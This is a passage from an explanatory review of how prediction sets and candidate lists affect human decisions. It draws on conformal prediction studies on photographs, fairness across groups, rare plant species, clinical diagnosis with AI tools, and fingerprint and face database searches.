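All of these figures depend on the monotonicity assumption for individuals. If only the weaker version about averages holds, a person who was right alone might pick a wrong candidate from a smaller set, as long as others improve enough to make up for it. Harm can then be higher, and the researchers can only give a range. The lower end is the previous figure, and the upper end adds every case in which people are wrong alone and the set contains the right answer. In the example with short sets, harm could range from 2.4% to 24.8%.

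A range this wide is of little use. With VGG-19, the upper end was about 23% at every threshold, the same as the share of photographs that people got wrong on their own. It would therefore be 23% even for a set of all 16 labels, which can't harm anyone.

The measure also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In medicine, wrongly excluding one serious diagnosis from the set might matter more than correcting ten mistakes about milder conditions. An average can hide that most of the harm falls on certain groups of people or cases.

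#### Optional sets can do harm too

Lists can still do harm when people don't have to answer from them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, optional top-10 lists lowered accuracy on one group of photographs from 52.2% to 30.1%. By the definition above, the lists did harm in at least 22% of those cases.

A strict system would have done still worse there. The lists contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs, so accuracy could have been at most 20%, and harm would have been at least 32%. Tuning on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this problem, because the top-10 lists contained the right label for 39 of the 40 ordinary photographs in the experiment. The argument for strict systems thus depends on new cases resembling those used for tuning. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez state this assumption and suggest future work on methods that handle changing data.

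A designer could also restrict people only where the model is reliable. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez already let people choose freely when a set is empty. They point out that a strict system could also leave some images entirely to the person, as Babbar and colleagues did, but didn't test this.

### Sets designed around people's mistakes

If people have to answer from the set, its only purpose is to help them pick the right answer. Conformal prediction instead builds sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage level. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that even at the best coverage level, these sets may not be the ones that help people most.

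Their example has three labels with true probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which the model knows exactly. The person often confuses label 1 with the other two but never confuses 2 with 3:

| Right answer | Person alone says 1 | Says 2 | Says 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

When some labels are missing from the set, the person chooses among the remaining ones in the same proportions. Conformal prediction adds labels in order of probability, so it can produce only {1}, {1, 2} or the full set. The person is right 40% of the time with {1}, 41% with {1, 2} and 49% with the full set.

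The best set is {2, 3}. It leaves out label 1, the most likely answer, but without that label the person always picks the right answer when the set contains it. The person is right in 0.35 + 0.25 = 60% of cases. Coverage is also 60%, compared with 100% for the full set, so a designer who chose between the two by coverage would pick the full set, even though the person is right less often with it.

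De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. With 16 labels, a computer can try all 65,535 non-empty sets, but the number doubles with each additional label.

They propose a faster "greedy" method. It needs a table of how often people confuse each pair of labels, which a designer can estimate from people's unaided answers. For each number k, the computer considers only the model's k highest-ranked labels. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the label that gives the highest estimated accuracy, until it has added all k. It then returns the set with the highest estimated accuracy among all those it checked, for any k. These include the conformal sets, so the estimated accuracy of the result is never lower than that of any conformal set.

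De Toni and colleagues tested the method on four versions of the noisy photographs, again with VGG-19. The table shows average accuracy, with the best coverage level chosen for the conformal sets.

| Noise level | People alone | Model alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
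| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy method gained between 0 and 1.4 percentage points. Results varied by somewhat less than a point across random splits of the data, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The gain from using conformal sets instead of no help was much larger. In tests with artificial data, where De Toni and colleagues could choose how error-prone the simulated person was, the greedy method sometimes gained 4 or 5 points.

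De Toni and colleagues simulated the choices from these sets. They took real unaided answers and calculated how the same people would choose from a set if they kept to the proportions in the confusion table. The greedy method also had access to the exact rule that generated the simulated choices, which no designer would have in practice. The 91.9% in the table is a simulated result at noise level 110, the level from the experiment with 2,751 people, and does not measure what those people achieved. When Straitouri and colleagues compared simulated and real choices for these photographs, they found a gap in accuracy, although both followed the same trend.

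Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend strict sets to groups of people who vote on the answer, and they simulate the choices in the same way. With one network, a group selected from five simulated people was right 98.5% of the time, versus 97.7% for a single person using the 2023 system. Part of that gain may come from having more people.

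The size of a greedy set also means something different from the size of a conformal set. In one of the artificial tasks, the greedy sets were larger on average than the conformal sets, but they were two to three times less likely to contain both the right answer and the label that people most often mistook for it. A large greedy set may therefore be easy to choose from, and a small one may leave out the model's top answer. People who have to answer from the set don't need to judge from its size whether to trust it. But if people were free to answer from outside the same sets, they could no longer take a short set as a sign that the model was confident.

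## When the same sets help some groups more than others

Coverage is an average, so it can be lower for some groups of cases than for others. If a designer knows which group each case belongs to, the simplest remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. This gives all groups about the same coverage, which many researchers came to treat as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, the follow-up to the three-task trial, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether sets with equal coverage also help people equally across groups.

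### What happened when coverage was equal

They assigned 200 people to each of three tasks and divided them evenly among no help, ordinary conformal sets, group-calibrated sets and average-k sets. All the sets aimed at 90% coverage. The procedure followed that of the earlier trial, with 50 test cases per person. The groups consisted of the people shown or heard in the material, not the participants:

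- In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose among 20 occupations. The groups were based on how old the person looked.
- In the second, they read up to 400 characters of a biography and chose among ten occupations. The groups were women and men.
- In the third, they heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose among eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

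Calibrating each group separately nearly removed the differences in coverage, but it made the sets much more unequal in size.

| Largest difference between groups | Photographs | Biographies | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ordinary sets | 11.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Coverage, group-calibrated sets | 2.6 points | 0.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Average size, ordinary sets | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
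| Average size, group-calibrated sets | 3.16 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The next table shows how much the sets helped, as odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds with a set divided by the odds without one. For someone who is right 60% of the time without a set, a ratio of 1.37 means an accuracy of about 67% with one, and a ratio of 0.91 means about 58%.

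| | Average-k sets | Ordinary sets | Group-calibrated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: under 25 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: 25 to 65 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: over 65 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings: women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings: men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

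On photographs, the model was most accurate for the youngest group, which also gained most from every kind of set. Cresswell and colleagues measured inequality by dividing the highest odds ratio in a task by the lowest. Group calibration raised this ratio from 1.26 to 1.51 on photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 on biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 on recordings.

The figure can't be below 1, so chance alone would usually raise it somewhat above 1, which makes it weak evidence that ordinary sets help groups unequally. The rise in all three tasks is better evidence against equal coverage, and Cresswell and colleagues had predicted it in their preregistered plan. But they didn't report a significance test for the rise, and if group calibration made no difference, all three figures would still rise about one time in eight. The apparent harm to the over-65 group is also uncertain, because only 91 of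 the 1,400 test photographs showed someone from that group, giving about 160 answers for each kind of help.

### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

If a model is weaker on one group, its sets for that group tend to have lower coverage. The only way to raise coverage without changing the model or the conformal score is to add candidates. The group's sets then contain the right answer more often, but they also contain more wrong candidates. The stronger group's sets become shorter, which makes its cases easier.

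Suppose two groups are equally large and the designer uses the rank of the right answer as the conformal score. In the easy group, the right answer ranks first in 90% of cases and second in another 5%. In the hard group, it ranks first in 60%, second in 25% and third in 5%. With a single threshold, every case gets two candidates, and coverage is 95% for the easy group, 85% for the hard group and 90% overall. With separate thresholds, easy cases get one candidate and hard cases get three, and coverage is 90% for both groups.

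The table shows how often the random guesser and the perfect recogniser would be right.

| | Easy group | Hard group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, single threshold | 47.5% | 42.5% | 5 points |
| Guesser, separate thresholds | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Recogniser, single threshold | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Recogniser, separate thresholds | 90% | 90% | none |

Equal coverage makes the gap twelve times as wide for the guesser but removes it for the recogniser. Someone who recognises the right answer in some cases and guesses in the rest would have to recognise it about 85% of the time for separate thresholds to narrow the gap. The participants in the trial were apparently closer to the guesser.

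Separate thresholds also raise the guesser's overall accuracy, from 45% to 60%. A designer who looks only at this average would prefer them, even though the hard group does worse.

### Equal set sizes instead

Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving all groups sets of the same average size, or singletons equally often, because unequal benefits were linked to differences in set size and singletons but not to differences in coverage. On recordings, for example, the coverage of ordinary sets differed by about four points between women and men, but the sets were almost the same size and helped almost equally.

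The biographies are an exception. The average-k sets for women and men differed in size by only 0.01 candidates, yet the odds ratio was 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men, a gap as large as the one with group-calibrated sets. Similar sizes evidently don't guarantee similar benefits. The trial also included no sets built to be equal in size, so the recommendation is based on a correlation.

Equal set sizes can leave coverage unequal. In the example above, the single threshold gives both groups two candidates, but the hard group's sets lack the right answer three times as often (15% against 5%). The accuracy gap between the groups also narrows mostly because the easy group does worse. Compared with separate thresholds, the guesser's accuracy rises 12.5 points on hard cases and falls 42.5 on easy ones.

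*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of conformal set on four datasets, with language models choosing the answers instead of people. On every dataset, methods with more equal set sizes across groups tended to help the groups more equally, and methods with more equal coverage tended to help them less equally. Each trend is based on only five methods.

The language models are a rough substitute for people. On the trial's three tasks, group calibration increased inequality with both, but by very different amounts. On biographies, the best-served group's advantage rose from 12% to 33% with people and from 6.9% to 8.1% with a language model. On recordings, it rose from 1% to 28% with people and from 11% to 79% with a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore propose testing with language models as a cheap first check before studies with people.

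They favour a method that clusters labels of similar difficulty and calibrates each cluster separately, without using the person's age, gender or race. It usually made set sizes more equal than group calibration did, and it combined fairly equal benefits with useful gains in accuracy. A method that limits set size directly gave the most equal benefits on photographs and biographies, but its sets were longer on average and less helpful.

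Average size can itself be misleading. Suppose group A gets an average of 2 candidates on easy cases and 5 on hard ones, while group B gets 1.5 and 4.5. Group A has longer sets in both kinds of case. But if 80% of A's cases are easy and 80% of B's are hard, A's overall average is 2.6 and B's is 3.9, so A appears better off. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this reversal, a form of Simpson's paradox, and suggests comparing the groups as if they had the same mix of cases. It also points out that equal coverage for women and men can hide large differences within particular occupations.

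### The case for equal coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) made the original argument for equal coverage in *With Malice Towards None*. They argue that if a system is supposed to give predictions that contain the truth 90% of the time, this should hold for every protected group. They anticipated the objection that one group might then get wider predictions, and replied that the extra width is useful because it shows users that predictions for that group are less certain. Forcing the widths to be equal would hide this uncertainty, whereas seeing it may prompt somebody to collect more data or measure more relevant features.

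In a case study, Romano and colleagues predicted how much medical care people would use, giving each person a range of values instead of a list of candidates. Ordinary conformal ranges had the same length for everyone, but contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. When the researchers calibrated the groups separately, coverage was about 90% for both, and the average length was 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people (on a logarithmic scale). The longer ranges showed that the model was less precise for white people, which the equal lengths had hidden.

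Researchers also still use equal coverage because stronger guarantees are hard to obtain. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls equal coverage a "pragmatic compromise" between average coverage and coverage for every kind of case.

Romano and colleagues deliberately separate the statistical task of describing uncertainty from the decision about how to act on it. Their argument is strongest when the reader is an auditor or a policymaker who can respond to a wide range by improving the model. A person who has to label one photograph in the next few seconds can't do that, and a longer list mainly makes their choice harder. Equal coverage makes the stated figure accurate for each group, but the trial gives good reason not to treat equal coverage as evidence that the groups benefit equally.

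### Rare species

The same conflict between coverage and size is much worse when the neglected groups are the possible answers, such as plant species. A designer can see which age group a photograph belongs to before building the set, but doesn't know a plant's species in advance, because that is what the user wants to find out. To guarantee coverage for each species, the designer has to give each one its own threshold and include every species that passes its threshold.

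*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* tests this on photographs of 1,081 species from the plant app Pl@ntNet. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal sets averaged 1.57 candidates and contained the right species for 90.7% of photographs. But for 421 species, the sets contained the right species less than half the time. Averaged over species instead of photographs, coverage was 52.5%. Overall coverage counts every photograph equally, so a species that appears once in 10,000 photographs can change it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

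(The count of 421 is approximate, because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. A species with a single test photograph can only score 0% or 100%.)

Separate thresholds solved the coverage problem, but the average set grew to 780 candidates. At this target, every set has to include any species with fewer than nine calibration photographs, including the 105 species that had none.

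#### A compromise between short lists and rare species

The compromise is to divide each model score by the species' share of the training photographs, then calibrate a single threshold as usual. Suppose a common species makes up 2% of the training photographs and gets a score of 0.60, while a rare one makes up 0.01% and gets 0.02. The adjusted scores are 30 and 200, so the rare species now ranks first. If the model scores were true probabilities and the shares were correct, this rule would give the highest possible coverage, averaged over species, for a given average set size.

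| | Average size | Species with coverage below 50% | Coverage averaged over species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 1.57 | 421 | 52.5% |
| Adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 | 75.5% |
| A threshold for each species | 780 | 0 | 97.6% |

The adjustment adds one candidate to the average set and more than halves the number of badly covered species, while keeping the 90% guarantee over all photographs. It doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for an individual species, and 180 still have poor coverage. Designers can also give extra weight to the species they care about most. In a test with 33 at-risk species, this raised coverage for those species and made the sets slightly longer, with no visible loss for the others.

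A second method uses a weighted average of the ordinary threshold and each species' own threshold. With one setting, about 106 species had coverage below 50%, and the sets averaged 7.6 candidates. The method guarantees only 80% coverage over all photographs, although measured coverage stayed near 90%.

#### What the simulated users can show

The simulated users were a random guesser, a perfect recogniser and mixtures of the two. Sets with a separate threshold for each species worked well only for users who nearly always recognised the right answer. Ordinary and adjusted sets worked for all types of user. The adjusted sets also made accuracy more even across species, raising it for the worst-served species and lowering it only slightly for the best-served ones.

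However, the simulation used only the 330 species with more than 100 photographs, because the others had too few for a reliable measurement. This excludes the rarest species, which are the main reason for the adjustment. The simulated users are also equally skilled with every species and never answer from outside the set. A real amateur probably knows common plants better than rare ones, and might reject an unfamiliar name even when it is on the list.

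### The same size can mean different things

Set size is a less reliable signal when coverage differs between groups. In the two-group example with a single threshold, a set of two contains the right answer 95% of the time for easy cases and 85% for hard ones. Someone who learned to trust such sets on easy cases would trust them too much on hard ones. With separate thresholds, sets of one and sets of three both have 90% coverage. Size then shows how far the model could narrow the choice, but not how likely the set is to contain the right answer.

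Rare species create a different problem, because a user who trusts short sets can usually be right and still misidentify every rare specimen. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 photographs of two look-alike plants show the common one, and the model always returns that species alone. Its single-species sets are right 99% of the time, but all ten photographs of the rare plant get the wrong name.

Designers could display the measured coverage for each combination of group and set size, but small groups make these figures imprecise. The trial had 299 calibration photographs of people over 65. If a designer used that many to measure coverage and divided them evenly among singletons, pairs and longer sets, a measured coverage of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

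## Lists of possible diagnoses shown to clinicians

Doctors worked with lists of candidate answers long before computers produced them. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which the doctor narrows down with questions, examinations and tests. Clinicians who see a model's list often have information about the patient that the model wasn't given. They can also order a test or refer the patient to a specialist instead of settling on one answer immediately. Their mistakes vary much more in seriousness than mistakes in labelling photographs of everyday objects.

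### Suggestions and scores for skin conditions

In an early experiment, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021, Jain and colleagues tested a tool that suggested possible skin conditions to clinicians who weren't dermatologists. Between them, 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners read 1,048 past cases, with photographs and medical histories. With the tool, the physicians' agreement with a panel of dermatologists rose from 48% to 58%, and the nurse practitioners' rose from 46% to 58%. The experiment compared using the tool with working unaided, so it doesn't show whether several suggestions are better than one.

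Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several displays. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose pictures of pigmented skin lesions. There were seven possible diagnoses. Participants gave an answer on their own and then another with help, which took one of several forms:

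- the model score for each of the seven diagnoses
- only the probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar pictures with known diagnoses

The seven scores raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the other two displays, a probability of malignancy and similar pictures, didn't improve it. A probability of malignancy can't help someone decide between two kinds of cancer, although Tschandl and colleagues think it may be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy. People spent 16.5 seconds per case on the similar pictures, compared with 4.6 seconds on the scores.

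The seven scores amounted to a ranked list of every possible label, so coverage was 100% and nobody could answer from outside the set. People who changed their diagnosis almost always switched to the model's top answer. Those who disagreed with the top answer usually kept their own diagnosis only if the model ranked it second or third. Seeing their diagnosis ranked there may have reassured people that it was reasonable, but the model is also more likely to give a high rank to a diagnosis that looks plausible to a doctor.

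To test misleading advice, the researchers changed the scores wherever the model's top answer was right, so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The 155 participants had a median gain of 9.5 percentage points with the ordinary scores and a median loss of 6.3 points with the altered ones. People at every level of experience did worse, including those with more than ten years. Showing the right diagnosis every time didn't protect them from over-relying on the model. A model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot than these random ones, because models tend to confuse conditions that look alike.

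Experience made people more selective. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the model's output, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts who were unsure of their first diagnosis gained 13.4 points, while confident experts gained nothing.

### Ranked lists from language models

Language models can suggest diagnoses without choosing from a fixed set of labels. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model designed for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are known as diagnostic puzzles. Two clinicians read each case, and each first wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other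 could also ask AMIE questions. The clinicians saw the images and tables in each report, but AMIE received only the main text.

| | Right diagnosis among the first ten | Right diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before any help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians after searching | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians after using AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their lists more often after using AMIE than after searching, but they ranked it first only 0.9 percentage points more often, a difference of about three cases. When a list contained the right diagnosis, clinicians ranked it first 49% of the time after using AMIE and 55% of the time after searching. Their lists were also slightly longer with AMIE (7.6 diagnoses, compared with 6.9).

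AMIE improved the lists more than the table suggests, because the clinicians in the search group happened to start with more accurate lists. With AMIE, clinicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of about 21 percentage points. With search, they added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about 8 points. AMIE therefore doesn't seem to have led clinicians to drop correct diagnoses more often than search did.

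AMIE alone did better than clinicians who used it, even though it was given less of each case. In at least 7% of cases, AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis and the assisted clinician's list didn't. Under-reliance may explain some of this, but the clinicians asked AMIE an average of about three questions per case, so they may never have seen some of the diagnoses on its full list.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Their scores rose after they saw a language model's candidate diagnoses, and junior doctors' scores no longer differed clearly from consultants'. But every physician answered first without the model and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again. With seven physicians at each level, the study could also have missed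 real differences between levels.

Access to a language model doesn't always help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without GPT-4. Median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from −4 to 8 points.

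#### One answer, five answers or an explanation

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether a list is better than a single answer. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to one of four groups. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. All the radiologists read the same 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description, and typed in a diagnosis.

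| | Single answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4's top answer was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no help (95% interval) | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Radiologists gave the top answer when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the top answer when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

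(Where the last two rows give a range, its ends are the figures for cases with right and wrong explanations.)

Radiologists who saw the list did not clearly do better than those who had no help. They were also more than twice as likely to give the model's top answer when it was wrong as those who saw only one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete to people, so they stop looking for others. This could explain why someone would stay within the list, but not why they would choose its first entry. In three of the seven cases where the top answer was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. The ranking may have encouraged people to stop at the first entry.

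These figures come from few cases. The top answer was wrong in seven cases for the list, five for the single answer and four for the step-by-step reasoning, and the cases were not all the same across formats. Some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others, and radiologists would have given some of them on their own.

GPT-4 was also less accurate when it had to produce a list, so the researchers separately analysed cases where all three displays were equally right or equally wrong. Participants' accuracy on these cases was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the single answer and 77.6% without help. With accuracy this high, GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of these cases, so they show little about how people respond to bad advice. Participants still did better with the reasoning than with the list in a second analysis, which covered all the cases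 and adjusted for whether the advice was right.

The experiment therefore gives reason to worry that ranked lists cause over-reliance, but it doesn't prove that they do. Newer models outperform GPT-4, so the top answer on a list today should be wrong less often, but that alone wouldn't make doctors better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Ruling conditions in and out

The lists in these experiments didn't vary in length according to a calibrated measure of uncertainty. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) looked for places in medicine where conformal sets might be useful. They interviewed four clinicians (a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow) about their work and how they would like to see an AI system's predictions. Lu and colleagues, not the clinicians, made the connection to conformal sets.

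They proposed two uses for prediction sets. The first is to rule out a dangerous condition. Doctors scan a stroke patient for bleeding before giving a drug that dissolves clots, because the drug would make bleeding worse. If a set left out bleeding, that could count as evidence against it, provided that sets very rarely leave it out when it is present. The second is to rule in critical conditions, so that an emergency department can give priority to patients whose sets contain one. The clinician who inspired this idea had described the opposite task, finding patients who were definitely healthy and could go home.

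Two of the clinicians suggested that software should sometimes hide low-confidence predictions. Variable-size sets usually grow longer in those cases instead. The radiologist didn't want percentages such as 83% or 87%, and preferred a few categories such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". A designer could base such categories on set size, after measuring each category's coverage.

Lu and colleagues then tested conformal sets on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. They measured ruling in by counting how many sets for malignant cases contained the right condition, and ruling out by counting how many sets for the other cases contained no malignant condition. The different kinds of set performed about equally well at a target coverage of 90%.

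The count for ruling out doesn't include the most dangerous mistake, a malignant lesion whose set contains only harmless conditions. Suppose that 137 of 1,000 patients have a malignant condition, about the same proportion as in the photographs. The sets include a malignant condition for 90% of these patients, and include none for 60% of the others. About 532 patients then get a set without a malignant condition, and 14 of those patients (2.6%) do have a malignant condition. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a malignant condition, the figure would be about 0.2%. The figure depends on how common malignant conditions are among the clinic's patients, and a doctor needs to know it before using a set to send someone home.

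The conflict between equal coverage and equal set size, described in the previous section, also arose with the photographs. When Lu and colleagues calibrated each skin tone separately, their measure of differences in coverage fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, while their measure of differences in set size rose from 3.5 to 9.7.

### The cost of leaving out a dangerous diagnosis

An extra harmless condition on a list may take up a few seconds of a doctor's time or lead to an unnecessary test, but leaving out melanoma can make the patient lose valuable time. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who thinks a patient probably has psoriasis but should perhaps still follow up as if it were melanoma, because failing to test for melanoma would be so harmful.

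Coverage gives equal weight to leaving out a melanoma and leaving out a harmless condition, even if leaving out the melanoma does 100 times as much harm.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missing from their sets | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless conditions missing from their sets | 40 of 980 | 99 of 980 |
| Coverage | 95% | 90% |
| Total harm | 1,040 | 199 |

System A has the higher coverage but does about five times as much harm. A designer who aimed only for coverage would choose it.

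Marri, Albadri and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis*, tested a phone app on patients at a skin clinic in India. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), a review of such studies, the app's first three suggestions included the right condition 86.1% of the time overall, but its sensitivity for malignant tumours was 10%. The lower figure seems to count only the first suggestion, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, a user who knew only the overall figure would have badly overestimated the app's ability to detect cancer.

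One remedy is to give each dangerous condition its own threshold. Doctors may need this for only a few diagnoses, so the sets wouldn't have to get as long as they did for plant species. But calibration cases may be scarce here too. With fewer than 99 melanomas in the calibration data, a 99% target would put melanoma in every set, so it would never be left out, but doctors would learn nothing from seeing it listed.

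#### From the right set to the right action

A set can contain the right diagnosis and still lead to the wrong decision. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore measure how often a patient with a severe condition would receive a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. For melanoma, they assign a loss of 10 to routine follow-up, 4 to referral to a dermatologist, 1 to a biopsy and 0 to urgent specialist care. Their program chooses a set and an action together, using a version of the worst-loss rule with an added penalty for harmful actions when a severe condition seems likely.

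In a test on stored chest X-rays from COVID-19 research, the harmful action was to do nothing about an abnormal X-ray. The program chose this action in 4.68% of severe cases without the penalty and in 0.54% with it. But the penalty also raised the average loss over all patients from 0.391 to 1.181, because the program chose cautious actions more often. Always taking the safest action would have given an average loss of 2.935.

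Rare diseases make it hard to prove that such a system is safe. In one collection of skin images, Li and Yu's program made no harmful choice in any of the 42 test cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer. But if the true error rate were 5%, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no errors in 42 cases. It takes 59 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Because Li and Yu tested many versions of their program at once, they needed a stricter standard, equivalent to about 200 cases without an error. They therefore did not certify the program for this cancer, although it passed the 5% test for severe skin cancers overall. None of their three image collections had enough evidence to certify an error rate below 1%.

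Another way to connect sets to decisions is to group diagnoses that call for similar treatment. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds such sets and applies them to skin conditions. A doctor who sees "melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma" can arrange urgent care without knowing which is right, but one who sees "melanoma, harmless mole" still has to decide whether the patient needs it. When a model can't distinguish melanoma from a mole, though, the set has to include both or risk leaving out the right one.

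### Variable-size sets are untested with clinicians

Searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no experiment that gave clinicians variable-size sets, so the advantage of these sets over fixed lists has not been shown with clinicians. Medical studies of conformal prediction mostly measure coverage and set size on stored data. *A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* (2024) describes sets as "particularly valuable for medical doctors" but tests them only on existing images. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022), a study of prostate samples, notes that it included no prospective validation, meaning a test on new cases as they arise.

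*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared three kinds of conformal set with the labels that several experts gave each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the right class, but often also included classes that the experts considered unlikely. Doctors might quickly dismiss these extra classes or order unnecessary tests because of them.

Results from members of the public may not apply to doctors. Short sets help most when people would otherwise guess among the candidates, and a specialist looking at a common condition rarely has to guess. The confident experts in Tschandl and colleagues' study gained nothing even from a full ranking. Shorter sets might help more on harder cases, since about half the clinicians who had listed the right diagnosis in McDuff and colleagues' experiment didn't put it first.

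A trial could randomly assign clinicians to see a ranked list of five diagnoses, an ordinary conformal set with the same coverage, or a conformal set with stricter thresholds for dangerous conditions. Clinicians would give their own diagnosis before seeing the candidates, then a final diagnosis and a plan for the patient. The researchers would count missed dangerous conditions and unnecessary referrals separately, and report both according to whether the candidates included the right diagnosis.

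## Candidate lists in fingerprint and face searches

Police forces and passport offices use software to search large databases for a fingerprint or a face. The software scores the stored images for similarity to the submitted image, which examiners call the probe, and returns the highest-scoring ones as a list of candidates. A person then decides which candidate, if any, matches the probe.

These lists often have a fixed length. In the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), a face examiner with the Michigan State Police testifies that two of the programs she used returned exactly 243 photographs or none, and that the FBI's returned exactly 50 or none. An empty list didn't mean that nobody in the database looked like the probe. In the ACLU's *Deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023), a manager in the same unit explains that an older program sometimes returned nothing, possibly because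 it couldn't locate the features of the face.

In the labelling experiments, the right answer was always one of the available labels, even when the set lacked it, but in a database search the right person may not be in the database. The correct decision is then to choose nobody, but a list that always has 243 candidates does not show when this is the case.

The coverage of such a list depends on how often the person is in the database and how often the software then ranks them high enough. If 60% of the people police search for are in the database, and the software lists 90% of those, coverage is 54%. Tests of software may measure only the ranking. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a US government test on 1.6 million police photographs, in which everyone searched for was in the database. Leading programs put the right person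 in the top ten for 80% to 97% of searches.

### The order of fingerprint lists

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's position in a list from an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) affects experts. They gave 23 working examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each list required 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. The researchers put the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and left it out of some lists.

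The matching print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions about it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When examiners wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to have chosen a print near the top, sometimes even though the correct print was further down the same list. The matching prints' scores had no effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) add in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

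The habit is understandable, because in ordinary casework most matches are the top candidate. But it means examiners partly repeat the software's judgement when they are supposed to check it.

### Choosing among eight similar faces

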